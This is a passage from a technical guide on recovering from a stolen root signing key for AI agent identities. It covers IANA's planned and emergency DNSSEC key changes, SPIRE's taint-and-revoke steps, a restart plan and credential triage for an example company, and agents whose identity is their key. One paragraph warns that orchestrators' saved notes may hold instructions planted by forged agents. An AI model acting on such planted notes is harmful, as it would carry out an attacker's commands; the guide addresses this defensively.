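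Both failures stopped legitimate traffic, which users notice. They don't notice when a verifier keeps an old key too long. Wessels and Arends report that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still listed the root key from 2010, which IANA had revoked in 2019. If the example company had 400 verifiers and the same share kept a stolen root, 14 of them would still accept the thief's forgeries, while every genuine agent worked normally. The company has to check that the old root is gone from each verifier, because a successful login with a new credential doesn't show that.

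### Planned and emergency changes

IANA's emergency plan for the same key has to achieve in weeks what the planned change did in years.

| | Planned change | Emergency change |
|---|---|---|
| New key available | More than two years before the switch | Within 48 hours, as an interim key if necessary |
| Notice to resolver operators | 21 months after the key appeared in the DNS | At least 30 days |
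| How resolvers learn the key | From a list signed with the old key, or from software updates | The same way if circumstances allow, otherwise by hand |
| Old key | Revoked three months after the switch | Revoked at the switch, if IANA still has it |

If IANA has lost the old key, it can't sign a revocation, so it expects resolver operators to add the new key manually. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lists destroying the compromised key before creating its replacement in another security module, but destroying the key doesn't disable a thief's copy. The emergency plan also requires IANA to revoke a compromised key, which takes a signature from that key, so if staff still have it, they have to sign the revocation before they destroy it.

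The 30 days' notice also leaves a thief about a month in which resolvers still accept the stolen key. Without the notice, IANA would cut off every resolver that hadn't updated. DNSSEC-Tools' *Emergency KSK Rollover (KSK Compromise)*, guidance for the owners of individual domains, instead accepts a gap in which genuine data can't be checked, on the grounds that false data that passes the checks is worse. Unlike the root, a domain has an operator one level up that can withdraw its endorsement of the stolen key, and DNSSEC-Tools tells owners to report the theft to that operator through a separate secure channel.

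The example company should accept the gap too. A month of forged payments would cost it more than a few days without agents, and it can reach its own verifiers directly.

### Tainting and revoking in SPIRE

SPIRE is a widely used open-source program that issues workload identities in the SPIFFE format. Its documentation calls a signing key and the matching certificate an authority, and operators replace one in four steps:

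1. **Prepare.** The SPIRE server creates a new authority and adds its public certificate to the bundle, the set of trust anchors that SPIRE distributes to verifiers.
2. **Activate.** The server starts signing with the new authority. The old one stays in the bundle.
3. **Taint.** The operator marks the old authority as compromised. SPIRE then replaces the credentials that it signed, without waiting for them to expire.
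4. **Revoke.** SPIRE removes the old authority from the bundle, and verifiers refuse its credentials once they receive the update.

An operator must taint an authority before revoking it. If SPIRE's own signing key has a certificate from a higher root, as in the example company, the operator uses a separate set of commands to taint and revoke that root.

Between the last two steps, every running agent has to switch to a new credential and the new bundle. SPIRE runs a helper on each machine that fetches both and passes them to programs that stay connected. An agent that reads its certificate only at startup needs a restart. An agent that has stored a token has to request another, and long-lived connections should close and reopen so that both sides check credentials again.

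Tainting avoids an outage because verifiers still accept the old authority during the switch, but this also lets anyone with a copy of the key keep using it until the operator revokes the authority. Waiting to revoke is reasonable when the company only suspects a leak or is replacing an old key as a precaution. After a confirmed root theft, the halt has already stopped the genuine agents, so the company gains nothing by waiting and should revoke the old root immediately.

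SPIRE's helper also needs a new identity. If it joined by proving its identity with evidence from the cloud platform, it can supply that evidence again. If it joined with a single-use token, it can't reuse the token and normally renews with the credential it already has. After a root theft, the operator should give each machine that joined with a token a new one.

### Restarting the example company

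Suppose the company halts its agents on a Monday morning after finding a forged root certificate. As before, it needs two days to bring the signers together and three days to reach the last verifier. The other times in this example are also assumptions.

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday | Confirm the stop |
| Monday to Wednesday | Find and fix the way in |
| Wednesday | Create the new root and certify four new issuing keys |
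| Wednesday to Saturday | Replace the anchor on 400 verifiers |
| Thursday morning | Bring the issuing services back, then re-enrol the orchestrators |
| Thursday afternoon | Resume reading and searching, on updated verifiers only |
| The following Monday | Resume payments |

**Confirming the stop.** If the verdict for a bank is still "cannot tell", the company keeps that connection closed and settles any pending transfers by hand. Staff should record each transfer they settle, or an agent may pay the same invoice again after the restart.

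The company should close the thief's way in before it creates a new root, because a thief who still has access can steal that one as well. It may never find out how the thief got in, just as Microsoft never learned how Storm-0558 obtained its key. In that case, the company should use a new security module and newly installed computers for the ceremony, and also replace the management system's key and the administrators' logins. Orchestrators should restart from clean software. Any notes they saved from work with forged agents may contain planted instructions, so staff should delete or review those notes before the orchestrators restart.

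The signers create the new root in a ceremony like the first one. They use it to certify four newly generated issuing keys, because the intruder may have copied the old ones. They also create a successor key and publish its hash to prepare for another theft.

**Updating the verifiers.** The management system installs the new anchor and deletes the old one in a single change. A verifier that still has the old anchor must stay halted, because resuming it would let the thief back in. The resume order, signed by three keyholders, can include the new root's hash, and each verifier can ignore the order unless that root is the only one it trusts. The 14 forgotten verifiers in the earlier calculation would then stay halted, and staff would soon hear that they were down.

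**Re-enrol issuers, then agents.** The issuing services come back first because the orchestrators need them. Each orchestrator generates a new key pair and shows where it is running and which software it runs. An employee compares this with the deployment records before approving a certificate. At five minutes each, four employees can approve 200 orchestrators in

200 × 5 / 4 = 250 minutes

or just over four hours. The orchestrators then sign tokens for their 50 sub-agents each, so nobody has to approve 10,000 sub-agents individually.

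**Low-risk work can resume first.** Agents can start reading invoices again on Thursday, while staff watch for credentials that nobody approved. Payments stay halted until every verifier has the new root. The payment service may be ready days earlier, but a forged agent could still change an invoice in a document store that trusts the old root, and a genuine agent would then pay the wrong account.

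### Sorting the old credentials

No agent may use a credential from the old root to get one from the new root. Otherwise the thief could forge a certificate for orchestrator 117, present it to the new issuing service and receive a genuine replacement under the new root. Removing the old anchor would not invalidate that replacement.

Making an exception for agents whose certificates were logged before the theft would save about four hours of approvals, which is too little to justify the risk. If the issuance log shows that orchestrator 117 received a certificate two months before the theft, the thief has the root key but perhaps not the orchestrator's private key, so the orchestrator could prove that it holds the key in that entry. However, this proof depends on the company's estimate of when the theft happened, and an intruder who reached the root may also have copied agents' keys.

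The log is more useful for deciding which past work to trust. The example company logs everything its root and issuing keys sign, but not the sub-agents' tokens. Over the 34-day window in the earlier example, its orchestrators would have received about 6,800 certificates. A program can compare each certificate with the approval records, so staff only need to review the mismatches.

| Old certificate | Likely explanation | What the company does |
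|---|---|---|
| In the log, with a matching approval | Genuine, unless someone deceived the approver | Keeps it as a record of past work |
| In the log, with no approval | A forgery, or missing paperwork | Reviews every action under it |
| Found at a service but missing from the log | A forgery that the service should have refused | Reviews the actions and repairs the service's checks |

Staff can judge a sub-agent's token by the orchestrator certificate above it. If that certificate is forged, every token below it is invalid. A certificate that matches the issuance log doesn't completely clear its tokens, because a thief may have stolen the orchestrator's key. The company therefore also checks large payments against invoices and orders.

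### Agents whose identity is their key

Re-enrolment works only if someone other than the agent can confirm its identity. Some agents have no issuer, and their identifier is their public key or a hash of it. Agents with their own blockchain wallets often work this way. Anyone who steals the private key can act as the agent, and the owner can't move the identifier to a new key unless the system provided for this beforehand. A burn token, as in Vouchsafe, can end such an identity but can't transfer it to a new key.

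Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, ties an agent to its key even more closely. A fixed formula computes all 416 weights of a small neural network from the agent's private key:

W = HKDF(sk, tag)

Here sk is the private key, tag is a fixed label and HKDF is a standard function for deriving secret values. The agent's first blockchain record commits it to those weights. Before each later step, the blockchain checks a proof that the weights still match. The proof does not reveal the key. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test network, through two restarts of its host computer. The network rejected none of the agent's steps, but it did reject a substitute with different weights.

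This protects against someone who swaps the network while keeping the name, but not against someone who steals the key. Suzuki's guarantees don't cover keeping the key safe. A thief can compute the same weights from the key and pass the same checks. In the experiments, agents with different keys behaved differently, while copies with the same key showed no difference. If the owner chooses a new key, the formula produces new weights that don't match the first record, so by the system's own test the result is a different agent.

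An owner can limit the damage by keeping money and permissions outside the agent's identity. The wallet can require a second key for large transfers, and partners can give the agent short-lived permissions that the owner can cancel. KERI's identifiers also start from a key, but they include a hash of the next key, which lets owners keep using them after a key is stolen.

Without such preparation, the owner has to move any money before the thief does and start a new agent under a new key. The owner then needs to tell partners about the change directly, not in a message signed with the old key.
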